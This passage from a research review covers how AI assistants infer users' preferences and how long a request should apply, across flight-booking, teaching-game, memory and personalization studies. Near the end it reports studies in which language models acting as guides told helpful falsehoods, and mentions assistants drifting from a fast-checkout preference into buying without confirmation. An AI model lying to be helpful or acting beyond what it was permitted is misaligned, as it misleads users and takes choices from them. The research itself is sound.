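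| What the listener relies on | Best flight found in new sets |
|---|---|
| Random choice | 33.3% |
| Only the flight that each message picks out (α = 1) | 52.8% |
| Only the message as a description (α = 0) | 57.8% |
| Both (α = 0.5) | 59.1% |
| Whichever single reading works better in each round | 62.9% |

The combined listener did about as well as one given the exact values of only three of the eight weights, which scored 60.2 per cent. It also benefited from comparing the customer's message with alternatives the customer could have written. Two versions that inferred the weights directly from the words, without this comparison, scored 53.6 and 52.7 per cent.

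The last row of the table is an oracle that uses the true weights to pick the better reading in each round, which shows how much the choice matters. The better of two scores equals their average plus half the difference between them. The two readings average 55.3 per cent and the oracle scores 62.9, so the readings must differ by about 15 points per round on average, although their overall averages are only 5 points apart. Combining them with a fixed α gains 1.3 points over the description reading alone, about a quarter of the oracle's gain.

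An assistant that could tell how far each request was meant to reach would probably gain less than the remaining 3.8 points. Two imperfect estimates differ partly by chance, so an oracle that always takes the better one gains partly from luck. Intended reach is also a poor explanation for the messages on which the two readings differed most. As expected, taking the message as a description worked far better for a long one that ruled out two airlines and discussed stopovers. But the chosen flight was the better guide for "the cheaper the better" and "like american airlines best", though both are general statements of taste. The flight worked better there because each message mentions only one feature, while the flight carries some information about all eight.

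An assistant has to work out whether the customer means a request to apply later and how much of her taste it covers. "The cheaper the better" can be a general preference and still leave seven weights unknown. A listener that used the words for price and the booking for everything else could do better than the oracle, which has to discard one reading each time.

### Why further requests help

With one or two messages, the words are more informative than the bookings. People tend to mention the features with the most extreme weights, which affect the most choices, whereas a single booking is consistent with many reward functions. As messages accumulate, the words become repetitive, while the bookings continue to add new comparisons.

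Suppose a customer likes JetBlue and mildly dislikes high prices. In the first round she writes "jetblue one", which suggests to the assistant that she likes JetBlue. In the second she writes it again, about a flight that costs $80 more than an otherwise identical Delta flight. The words add almost nothing new, but the booking shows that she will pay at least $80 extra for JetBlue. In the third round JetBlue costs $300 more, and she writes "the delta one". As a description of her tastes, this would wrongly suggest that she likes Delta, but the booking shows that she won't pay $300 extra for JetBlue. She has never mentioned price, yet the assistant now has a fair idea of how much extra she would pay to fly JetBlue.

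With more messages, the combined listener's lead over the bookings-only listener generally shrank, while its lead over the descriptions-only listener grew. The lead over the descriptions-only listener became statistically significant only from the fifth message on, and fewer than 50 test rounds had at least five messages.

The bookings were also noisy because the listener had to work out from the message which flight the customer meant, and its network got this right only 74 per cent of the time. When Lin and colleagues skipped the rounds the network got wrong, the lead over the description-only listener after six messages rose from about 2 points to 6. A booking site could avoid these errors by letting the customer click on the flight as well as describe it.

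### Praise, orders and descriptions

People who teach over many rounds do more than make requests. In *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback*, Sumers, Ho and colleagues (2020) recorded 104 pairs playing a ten-level game. One player, the learner, steered a robot to collect coloured shapes. The other could see what each shape was worth and sent chat messages between levels. The learner had eight seconds per level, enough to reach only one of four corners, each of which held five objects.

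About 63 per cent of rounds contained praise or criticism, such as "Good job". Descriptions, such as "I think Yellow is bad", appeared in 34 per cent, and instructions, which said what the learner should have done, in only 6 per cent. Teachers began with descriptions and moved towards praise as the learners improved. Sumers and colleagues suggest that instructions were rare because spelling out the best route took more effort than saying which shapes were good. A description therefore does not always indicate a long horizon, since it may be the easiest thing to say.

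Their model turns every message into two things, a sentiment score ζ and a list *f* of the features that the message is about:

ζ ≈ f · w

For a description, *f* contains the features it names. For "You should have gone top left", *f* contains the features of the objects in that corner, and for "Good job", the features of whatever the learner has just collected. The learner then looks for weights that explain the scores. "Good job" names no features, so it is informative only through the behaviour it refers to, much as a pure label is informative only through the flight it picks out.

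Sumers and colleagues built three artificial learners and had 148 new people each teach one of them. Scores are percentages of the highest possible score, averaged over ten levels.

| Learner | Score |
|---|---|
| Literal | 34.7 |
| Neural network | 35.0 |
| "Pragmatic" | 42.8 |
| Human | 44.3 |

The human learners had extra help because they could see their own scores. The "pragmatic" learner differed from the literal one in two ways. It treated a bare phrase such as "pink circles" as praise, and after each message it lowered the weights of all features the message left out. The second rule is harsher than the complete-reward reading, which only sets those weights to zero.

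The rule suited this game because the same kinds of object kept coming back and the teacher had up to ten levels in mind, so a shape she never mentioned was probably not worth collecting. If applied to the request "jetblue one", the rule would lower the other seven weights, including those of features the customer likes. The live comparison also tested both changes together, so it doesn't show how much of the 8-point gain came from interpreting what the teacher left unmentioned.

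### What newer models add

Both systems are now outdated. Sumers and colleagues found features by matching words against patterns and took sentiment from a word list, while Lin and colleagues had to train their own networks on a few thousand messages. Large language models can read such messages without special training, but inferring a person's weights from them is a separate skill.

Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested that skill on a flight task derived from FlightPref, with four features and no messages about preferences. In each of five rounds, the assistant saw which of three flights a simulated customer chose. It then had to predict her choices from new sets of flights.

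| Assistant | Correct after one round | Correct after five |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 40% | 42% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | 51% |
| Llama 3 70B | 45% | 58% |
| People | 39% | 47% |
| Gemma 2 9B, as released | 37% | 37% |
| Gemma 2 9B, trained on correct answers | 50% | 61% |
| Gemma 2 9B, trained on an ideal assistant's guesses | 57% | 76% |
| Ideal Bayesian assistant | 58% | 81% |

Training worked best when the models imitated an assistant that applies Bayes' rule exactly, including its wrong guesses in early rounds. Unlike the correct answers, those guesses show how much one can reasonably conclude from the evidence so far. The trained models also did better at recommending hotels and products, which they hadn't practised.

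Van Steenkiste and Linzen (2026) report in *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians* that released models often assume everyone wants the cheapest option. This assumption hurts their performance with randomly generated customers. When Qiu and colleagues brought in 500 real people, the released models did well from the start because real preferences are fairly predictable, but the models still didn't improve as they saw more choices.

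In *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs*, Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026) later studied what the training changes. The Gemma model trained on the ideal assistant's guesses made the same recommendation as that assistant 84 per cent of the time, compared with 69 per cent for the one trained on correct answers. The researchers could partly decode from each model's internal activity what it had inferred about the customer. The model trained on correct answers had inferred more than it used in its recommendations. In a film recommendation task, *Learning What to Ask and What to Believe* (2026) instead trains a model to write down its estimates of eight weights and a score for every film before it recommends one.

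The models in the table date from 2024 and 2025, so their scores are a poor guide to what the best models of late 2026 can do. These tests also leave out the JetBlue problem, because the customers reveal their tastes through choices and never describe them.

Abi Nader, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *QuickLAP*, combine free speech with actions. A driver corrects a simulated car with the steering wheel while saying something like "Stay away from the cones". For each feature, a language model judges whether the remark concerns it, how far its weight should move and how sure it is. The program then updates each weight:

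new weight = old weight + (v · d + s) / (v/g + 1)

Here *d* is how much the steering changed the feature, *s* is the shift the words suggest, *v* is large when the words are vague, and *g* is large when the remark concerns this feature. With *g* = 1 and a clear remark (*v* = 0.1), the weight moves by 0.09*d* + 0.91*s*, so the change depends mostly on the words. With a vague remark (*v* = 9), it moves by 0.9*d* + 0.1*s*, which is mostly the effect of the steering. If the remark doesn't concern the feature, *g* is close to zero and the weight stays close to its old value, rather than being lowered or set to zero.

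In simulations, and in a pilot study with 12 experts, a version that updated from the words alone did about as well as the full method. Among 15 non-experts, the full method made significantly smaller errors than either words or steering alone. The simulated drivers named the relevant feature, with remarks such as "avoid the obstacle". The non-experts often used instructions like "move to the right lane", which specify where the car should go but not what the driver wants to avoid.

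## Language-model assistants: one request or a standing preference

A user reading on her phone tells an assistant to "keep it short". A week later, at her desk, she asks it to explain a contract, and the assistant must decide whether her earlier words still apply. The same question arises when someone says "book the cheapest" about a flight and later asks for a hotel. An assistant that forgets everything between conversations rarely faces this problem, but many assistants now remember what users have said, so a remark about one choice can influence replies months later.

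Each way of taking such a request corresponds to a horizon.

| What the user may have meant | "Keep it short" | "Book the cheapest" | Horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just this once | This reply | This flight | 1 |
| For this task | Every reply about this document | Every booking for this trip | Perhaps 5 to 20 |
| From now on | Every later reply | Every later booking | Hundreds or more |

A latent-horizon listener would give each row a probability and combine the results. But the horizon is only the number of later choices, and an assistant also needs to infer which choices the instruction covers. A user may, for years, want short answers at work and long ones at home. In the mushroom model, this is like a guide with a long horizon whose advice applies to only one part of the forest. An assistant that learns a single weight for "short" and uses it everywhere will be wrong in one of the two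 settings. It needs a separate weight for "short at work", just as "red and spotted" could need its own weight in the forest.

How readily an assistant should extend a request depends on the cost of each mistake. Let *p* be the probability that the user meant the request to last. On each later occasion, applying a one-off request costs her *a*, and dropping a lasting one costs her *b*, because she has to repeat herself. The assistant should apply the request if p · b is greater than (1 − p) · a, which means

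p > a / (a + b)

If wrongly carrying an instruction over to later requests is as bad as making the user repeat it, an assistant should carry it over when the probability that the user meant it as a standing preference is above 0.5. If a wrong booking is nine times as bad as the user having to give a reminder, the threshold is 0.9. So an assistant may reasonably carry over "keep it short" on evidence that would be too weak for "book the cheapest".

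### Wording that marks the scope

People sometimes say how long a request should last. *Role-aware Heuristic Episodic Attention for Conversational LLMs* (2026) contrasts "Keep all future answers under 200 words" with "Summarize this article in 200 words". Its method uses simple rules and a small language model to decide whether each message sets a lasting constraint. If a message does, the method gives it to the assistant again before every later reply, whatever the topic.

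*CarryOn* (2026), which describes a memory system for robot assistants, gives a language model written rules for the same decision. The model should store "always cook 2 eggs from now on", but not "I don't want meat today" or "no salt this time", which fall under the rule "Do NOT write one-off / session-scoped wishes". *DyadMem* (2026), a benchmark of long-term memory, has similar labelling rules. They count "From now on default to answering me in Chinese" as a long-term memory, but not "the cheapest Beijing–Shanghai flight is 680".

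*TellOnce* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that learns from users' corrections to coding agents and also recognizes the case in the middle row of the table. It treats "for this refactor only, add no dependencies" as temporary and "in this project, do not add new dependencies" as a rule for one project. If a user who normally wants concise answers says "be detailed this time", the system keeps her stored preference, but it changes that preference if she says "from now on, be more detailed". When the system can't tell how far a correction reaches, it stores no lasting rule, in effect treating the correction as temporary.

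All these examples contain a phrase such as "this time" or "from now on" that shows whether the request is meant to last. When a request has no such phrase, as with "keep it short", a pragmatic listener would consider the options the user was choosing between. If three flights differ only in price, "book the cheapest" is enough for the assistant to make that booking, but it is very weak evidence of how the user would trade price against comfort on another trip. The request is much stronger evidence that the user cares about price if the cheapest flight leaves at five in the morning and stops twice, but rules based only on wording would treat the two cases alike.

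### Training a model to keep feedback in its place

A model can apply a request too broadly even when the request clearly states its scope. Stephan, Khazatsky and colleagues (2024), in *RLVF*, gave a model feedback such as "Don't use emojis when drafting emails to my boss". When they simply put the feedback in the prompt, the model followed it but also changed its replies to requests that the feedback didn't cover.

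Their remedy, called C3PO, trains the model on three kinds of request. Suppose the user wants only code, with no explanation, in reply to specific Python coding questions:

- An in-scope request is one the feedback covers, such as "Write a basic Queue class in Python".
- A near-scope request resembles those but falls outside the feedback, such as "Is Python or Julia more popular for NLP?"
- An out-of-scope request has nothing to do with it, such as "When did the Haitian revolution begin?"

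GPT-4 writes the first two kinds, and the third comes from an existing collection. The model answers all of them as it normally would. It then revises its in-scope answers to follow the feedback. Training minimizes the sum

loss = L_DPO(in-scope) + λ₁ · L_SFT(out-of-scope) + λ₂ · L_SFT(near-scope)

The first term falls as the model favours its revised answers more strongly over its original ones. The other two terms, weighted by λ₁ and λ₂, penalize the model for moving away from its original answers where the feedback doesn't apply.

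Stephan and colleagues tested this on Mistral 7B, a small open model, using 100 pieces of feedback. The overall score in the table is the average of the first column and one minus the second, so a model that ignored the feedback would score 0.5.

| Method | Follows feedback where it applies | Changes replies elsewhere | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback in the prompt | 0.68 | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| The same, reasoning first about whether it applies | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.58 |
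| Training on the revised answers | 0.47 | 0.27 | 0.60 |
| The same, plus original answers elsewhere | 0.37 | 0.13 | 0.62 |
| First term of C3PO only | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.40 |
| C3PO | 0.56 | 0.15 | 0.71 |

The penalties account for most of the difference. Without them, the model does worse overall than one that ignores the feedback. The model with penalties follows the feedback somewhat less than a prompted model does but changes far fewer other replies. The second column counts changes in either direction, so some of the remaining 0.15 may be random variation between two answers.

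The method needs a separate training run for each piece of feedback, with 1,920 near-scope and out-of-scope requests, including those set aside for testing. Stephan and colleagues also trained ten pairs of feedback separately and added the resulting model changes together, which worked about as well as using each change alone. They treated all the feedback as lasting, and each piece specified where it applied. The model therefore had to recognize an email to the boss, for example, but not determine whether the user meant one email or all of them.

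Much of the later work leaves the model unchanged and stores preferences as text, which makes them easy to add or correct. But this brings back the weakness shown in the first row of the table, because the model receives a preference along with requests that may be unrelated to it.

### Remembered preferences in the wrong place

*OP-Bench* (Hu, Long and colleagues, 2026) measured how much memory adds to this problem. It tested six models on 1,700 questions written about 20 users, with four kinds of memory and with none. Adding memory lowered the overall score by 26.2 to 61.1 per cent. That score also covers flattery and repetitiveness, so the questions unrelated to anything the user had said are a better guide here. Without memory, GPT-4o-mini scored 99.9 out of 100 on those questions for leaving out personal details. It scored 77.6 with a system that looks up past messages and 38.0 with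 MemU, which writes summaries of the user.

A model without memory scores almost perfectly only because it has no personal details to misuse, so the difference between the two memory systems is more informative. More elaborate systems tended to do worse, and all of them tended to retrieve memories even when none were relevant. Hu and colleagues also found that models gave the retrieved memories more than twice as much attention as the question, after adjusting for length. This may be why the models overused the memories, though attention measurements are weak evidence of what causes an answer.

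Newer models make the same mistake when the preference is on topic. *BenchPreS* (2026) gave ten models style preferences along with formal tasks, such as applying to a bank for a loan. Models that applied the preferences more often in appropriate cases also applied them more often in inappropriate ones. Gemini 3 Pro hardly distinguished between the two, applying preferences in 88.7 per cent of appropriate cases and 86.5 per cent of inappropriate ones.

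The cleanest comparison is in *PairPref* (Lu, Wu and Zhang, 2026), which kept the preference and the request the same and changed only the circumstances. In one pair, a user who drinks only hand-poured coffee asks what to order at a market counter. She has plenty of credit on her wristband in the first situation and only enough for the self-serve urn in the second. Across 1,227 such pairs, models either picked one of four ready-made replies or wrote their own.

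| Model | Picked suitable replies in both situations | Wrote suitable replies in both | Used the preference in both written replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.4% | 9.3% | 88.7% |
| Kimi K3 | 59.5% | 10.6% | 83.6% |
| GLM-5.3 | 58.4% | 5.7% | 90.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 57.9% | 17.9% | 71.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 57.9% | 18.3% | 75.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 55.2% | 13.5% | 81.3% |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 54.1% | 12.7% | 81.2% |
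| Grok 4.6 | 23.6% | 3.6% | 92.0% |

Picking at random would succeed in 12.5 per cent of pairs, so most models can tell the situations apart when they choose from a list of answers. They rarely do so when they write their own answers. Claude Opus 5 picked the urn coffee from the list, but in its own answer it told the user to skip the urn and get coffee at another shop later.

That answer isn't obviously wrong, since someone who drinks only hand-poured coffee might rather wait. The low scores for written replies depend partly on how strongly one believes a preference should give way. Lu and colleagues also dropped pairs in which a model covered both possibilities, as in "choose X if alone, but Y if with company", though such a reply can be sensible when an assistant is unsure. But it would take a great many disputed cases to explain why models used the preference in both situations at least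 71 per cent of the time.

A stricter prompt, which told models that a preference can be true without applying, helped more with picking than with writing. When picking, Claude Opus 5 used the preference in the wrong situation 3.6 per cent of the time, down from 11.5, but seven of the eight models also used it less where it applied. In written replies, GPT-6 Astra still used the preference in both situations 54 per cent of the time, down from 71. Matching by topic doesn't separate the two situations either. A classifier that saw only the preference and the request judged that the preference applied to both situations in 99.4 per cent of pairs, because both share a topic, such as coffee.

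This gap between picking and writing is a reason to measure the decision and the reply separately. *Over-Personalization Is a Decision Failure* (2026) does this by having models label each stored preference "Apply" or "Suppress" as well as answer the request.

In these tests the preference is already recorded, whereas in *Why Bother Me Again?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) assistants had to learn it from the user's reactions. The preferences were about the help itself, such as how much to explain or whether to ask before acting. The study based four simulated users on characters from two television comedies, disguised so that models couldn't rely on knowing the programmes. Each user had 14 preferences, with one version for work and one for private life. The two versions differed in 18 of the 56 pairs across the four users. Over 99 sessions, the users reacted to what the assistant did without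 saying which option they preferred.

The best memory was a plain file of notes that the assistant read in full. With it, assistants chose the right setting 59.2 per cent of the time, compared with 49.6 per cent without memory and 45.2 per cent by chance. Three systems that looked up past material did no better than assistants without memory. But when a preference differed between work and private life, assistants with the file got both settings right in 14.4 per cent of cases, compared with 21.8 per cent without memory. With only 18 such pairs the drop could be chance, but there is no sign that memory helped. In 26.9 per cent of cases the assistant used the setting from one context in the other. For example, one user asked for one task at a time in a personal session. The assistant saved this as a general rule and followed it at work, where the user wanted something else.

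When Li and colleagues told the assistants the right setting for the current context, the assistants chose correctly in both contexts 99.5 per cent of the time. So these errors came almost entirely from what the assistants had learned or could find in memory. In the coffee example, by contrast, the model had all the information it needed but still gave the preference too much weight.

An assistant can also judge a preference's scope correctly but give it the wrong weight. *PersEvalBench* (2026) describes a user with severe social anxiety who needs private one-to-one sessions and once said she prefers female practitioners "if possible". An assistant that searches for an urgent dermatologist's appointment mainly by the doctor's gender has turned a mild preference into a requirement. *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (2026) allows for differences in weight by asking models whether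 a preference should play no part in the answer, support it or dominate it. In the mushroom model, these correspond roughly to zero, moderate and very large weights.

Telling assistants to hold back has a drawback, because they also fail to extend preferences that should carry over. *Towards Natural Personalization* (2026) tested models on new situations in which an earlier preference implied a related one for the same underlying reason. The models scored lower on these than on questions about the original preference. A reminder to consider the user's preferences raised the scores of several models, but it could plausibly also make over-application worse.

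None of this work tests horizon inference itself. Lu and colleagues supply each preference as still valid, and Li and colleagues give their users settings that last for weeks or months. The models therefore have to decide where a lasting preference applies, but not how many bookings a speaker had in mind when she said "book the cheapest". Neither study varies the options the user had when she spoke. The closest test may be a separate check by Zhou and colleagues of whether their system keeps the right corrections and gives them the right scope, but that system chooses one rule to store without weighing several horizons.

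### What the remedies cost

One remedy is to store the context along with the preference. Zhou and colleagues built a system that records, for each lasting correction, the behaviour the user wants, where it applies and any exceptions. When possible, the system also writes a check that it can run on later work. They first compared ways of supplying such rules, using 19 tasks from one person's history with coding agents and averaging the results over six models.

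| What the agent received | Preferences followed |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 31.6% |
| Memories found by Mem0, a memory system | 42.5% |
| Every rule, as text | 55.0% |
| Only the relevant rules, as text | 54.0% |
| The relevant rules with scope and checks | 70.1% |

Picking out the relevant rules made no difference here, and in larger tests with three simulated users it reduced violations by only 1.0 to 4.8 percentage points. The checks reduced violations more. On ClawArena, a set of workplace-style tasks, GPT-5.6 Luna broke at least one preference in 49.8 per cent of rounds when it had the relevant rules as text, and in 34.7 per cent when the system also checked its work.

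These figures are weak evidence about over-application. A violation means breaking a preference that applies, so an agent that followed a rule where it didn't belong would usually not be counted. The agents' task scores stayed within about 1.6 points of the best alternative, so misplaced rules probably did not lower performance much. The approach also takes extra computation. A single correction can trigger several model calls to interpret it, compare it with existing rules and test a new check on three to nine examples, and later replies may need up to three rounds of revision.

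The record also has to include preferences that have ended. *HabitusMem* (2026) marks a preference as withdrawn instead of deleting it, because otherwise the assistant might suggest the same thing in different words without realizing it. But more detailed records don't help if the context in them is wrong, as when the assistant filed "one task at a time" as a general rule.

Inferring scope from wording takes much less compute, since a small classifier can do it. If the classifier misses a lasting request, the user has to repeat it, but if it marks a one-off request as lasting, an assistant that rereads stored instructions before every reply will keep following it until someone removes it. Usually the second mistake is worse, so the probability threshold for storing a request should be above 0.5.

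An assistant can also ask, "Just this time, or always?" Suppose it thinks the two are equally likely, a wrong booking causes the user 9 units of inconvenience, and having to remind the assistant causes her 1. Without asking, it should not apply the request to later bookings. This causes her an average of 0.5 units of inconvenience per later booking. If answering the question causes her 1 unit, asking is worthwhile when there will be more than two later bookings. If the task will never recur, asking only bothers her. The calculation overstates the benefit of asking if one reminder from her would settle the matter for good.

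Wu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Now, Use Later*, tested a harder task, asking about preferences the user hadn't mentioned. They gave 20 simulated users 284 standing rules in total, such as avoiding crowded or loud events. Agents first helped each user with everyday tasks and could ask questions as they worked. Later they had to act while the user was offline. Without special instructions, the eight models handled 15.0 to 23.7 per cent of the later tasks correctly. When the researchers told the models the relevant rule, they handled 82.5 to 96.7 per cent correctly. The first scores are low partly because the researchers kept only rules that an uninformed agent would tend to break.

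Telling the models that they could ask about standing preferences had little effect on most of them. GPT-5.4 asked roughly one such question per hundred sessions. When the instructions required a question in every session, seven of the eight models complied, but only 6.0 to 10.4 per cent of their questions concerned a rule that mattered later. Claude Opus 4.7 asked each user about 29 questions, more than most people would tolerate, to discover around two of the 14 rules. Its success rate rose from 22.2 to 32.1 per cent.

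This result isn't evidence against asking about a request the user has just made. The hard part for these agents was identifying what to ask about, and a request like "book the cheapest" already makes that clear. A question about the request's scope should be far more efficient, but Wu and colleagues didn't test one.

Finally, the user can set the scope herself, by saying "for this project" or by editing what the assistant has stored. The assistant then doesn't have to guess, but she has to think about later choices while she is busy with the present one, and she may not foresee what they will be. A scope that she set sensibly can also grow. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of assistants with lasting memory, describes how a preference for fast checkout can gradually turn into permission to buy things without confirmation. The user never asked for that, so she has no reason to look for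 it in her settings. An assistant can limit the damage by letting a current instruction override a stored rule, as Zhou and colleagues' system does, but this helps only if the user is there to give that instruction.

### Language models as guides

An assistant that gives advice or hands part of a job to another agent has to choose its own words for a listener. *How do Large Language Models Navigate Conflicts between Honesty and Helpfulness?* tested seven models in that role in 2024, using the mushroom game. As in the experiments with people, a higher λ means the guide favours the tourist's reward over truth.

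The first experiment gave language models the free-choice task that people had done. Two of the models, Llama 2 and Mixtral, were available both before and after training on human preferences. That training made both of them truthful more often and helpful more often. Asking models to reason step by step generally made them more helpful, but often less truthful.

| Model | λ, answering directly | λ, reasoning first |
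|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 Chat | 0.68 | 0.90 |
| Mixtral Instruct | 0.50 | 0.85 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| GPT-4 | 0.35 | 0.32 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.32 | 0.35 |

People with neutral instructions had a λ of 0.55 in the same task. GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo always told the truth and were generally helpful, so a model could do both when it had enough statements to choose from. The smaller models' reasoning tended to focus on what would help the tourist, and more of the falsehoods they then told were helpful.

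In the second experiment, the only options were to make a given statement or stay silent. With neutral instructions, GPT-4 Turbo never made a false statement, however helpful it would have been. When the instructions stressed helpfulness and the model reasoned first, it was more likely to make a false statement the more helpful that statement would be. People behaved similarly without being told to be helpful. In a third experiment, about houses and restaurant meals, the GPT models favored honesty more strongly.

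Every tourist in these experiments had one choice to make, so the results don't show whether a model would start describing green mushrooms to a tourist with several choices ahead. The models are also more than two years old, and nobody seems to have repeated the test with current ones. To test the effect of the horizon, researchers would only need to show the models the same itineraries of one, two or four patches that the human guides saw.
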